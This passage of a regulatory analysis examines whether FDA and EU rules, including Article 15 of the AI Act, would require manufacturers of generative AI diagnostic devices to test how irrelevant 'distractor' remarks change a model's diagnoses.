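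According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), manufacturers would set the scope of testing, the scoring and the pass marks in advance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should choose those pass marks. The objection also applies to tests with distractors, where someone has to decide whether a model may change 1% or 5% of its correct diagnoses, and whether to use typical remarks or the most misleading ones a researcher can find.

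The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers would repeat the benchmarks periodically, and independent clinicians would review samples of real cases. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports this, arguing that monitoring finds failures that no study before sale could predict. That justifies monitoring, but not omitting a distractor test, which a manufacturer can run cheaply before any patient is at risk. Clinicians who review a sample also see only one answer per case, so they can judge whether it is wrong but not whether an irrelevant remark caused the error. Finding that out would require rerunning the case without the remark.

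It is unclear whether any generative AI device is on the US market. A spokesperson for the US health department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. But Innolitics cites an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 as a narrow use of a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative AI device.

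### What the comments asked for

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Commenters disagree about what to test. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes broad claims of "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. It also wants objective criteria for risk levels, and standards that industry and standards bodies help to write.

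The Chamber has a point about distractors, because relevance depends on the task. A relative's leukaemia is irrelevant to a test for glandular fever but may matter to a model that estimates inherited risk. A general exam could still include distractors if doctors checked that each one was irrelevant to the question.

Another dispute is over who should be responsible for these devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This seems right for a distractor test, which requires many controlled runs of the same model. A doctor who sees each patient once can't easily tell that a different opening remark would have changed the diagnosis. But hospitals know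 better than developers what irrelevant text their records contain, so they would need to supply some of the test material.

The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027, according to Taylor. Covington warns that formal policy could still be months or years away.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since 2021, requires software to perform repeatably and reliably for its intended use. It places software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, AI medical devices that need such an assessment count as high-risk and must also meet the Act's requirements.

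Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people. If it keeps learning after sale, the manufacturer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. This could happen if a sepsis model retrained on records of antibiotic orders that its own alerts had prompted.

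The wording suits spurious inputs, such as a typing error or an invented symptom, better than irrelevant ones, because a patient's true remark about a neighbour's cat is neither an error nor an inconsistency. The general duty of robustness probably covers such a remark, and the Act's preamble mentions resilience to unexpected situations. A notified body could reasonably conclude that a model isn't robust if the remark changes its diagnosis, but the article sets no limit on how often this may happen.

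The Act separately requires suitable training and test data. Manufacturers must check the data for bias and consider the setting where the system will operate. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand. As with the FDA's change plans, a manufacturer can have certain changes to a learning system assessed in advance.

The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its medical device assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate assessment and can combine the documentation. These requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to August 2, 2028, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation applies on its own. A device on sale before that date must meet the AI Act's requirements only if its design later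 changes significantly.

That regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's performance after sale and to report serious incidents. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. Reporting such a rise could reveal a pattern that no single wrong diagnosis would prove, provided somebody recognises the errors.

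### Who would have to run a distractor test

Suppose a company wants to sell a language model that reads a written case and suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. A distractor test of the model might use several hundred cases.

| Text | Does it bind this company? | Effect on a distractor test |
|---|---|---|
| US quality rules | Yes | The company must assess and control the risk but can choose the method |
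| FDA draft of January 2025 | No | Recommends robustness testing "as appropriate" |
| FDA guidance on change plans | No, but the company must follow its approved plan to use it | Compulsory for planned updates if the plan includes it |
| Capsule endoscopy special controls | No, they cover another type of device | None |
| FDA discussion paper of August 2026 | No | Suggests related tests for discussion |
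| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Requires reliability; a notified body can ask for further tests |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | From August 2, 2028 | Requires robustness; a notified body can ask for further tests |

None of these texts explicitly requires the company to run the test. The binding ones require a result, such as a controlled risk or a robust system, which the company could try to demonstrate in another way. One FDA reviewer might ask for the test before authorising the device, while another might not. If asked, the company would have to provide the test or persuade the reviewer that other evidence was enough.

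The company would still find it hard to justify skipping the test. US and EU rules require manufacturers to address foreseeable hazards, and this one is foreseeable because researchers have repeatedly shown that irrelevant sentences change language models' diagnoses. A test of several hundred cases also costs very little compared with a clinical study.

The FDA could require the test by authorising the first such device through the De Novo route and making the test one of the special controls, which would also apply to later devices of the same type. Like any perturbation test, it should be paired with a relevant change that ought to alter the diagnosis.

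In the EU, a harmonised standard could describe the test. Such standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. That would give most manufacturers a strong reason to run the test without forbidding a better method.

Even a compulsory test would not cover every model that people consult about symptoms. MedTech Dive notes that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under FDA oversight, and coverage under the EU's Medical Device Regulation depends on whether the manufacturer intends a medical use. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may therefore never have had to show a medical regulator how mentioning an old ankle sprain affects the chatbot's answer about chest pain.
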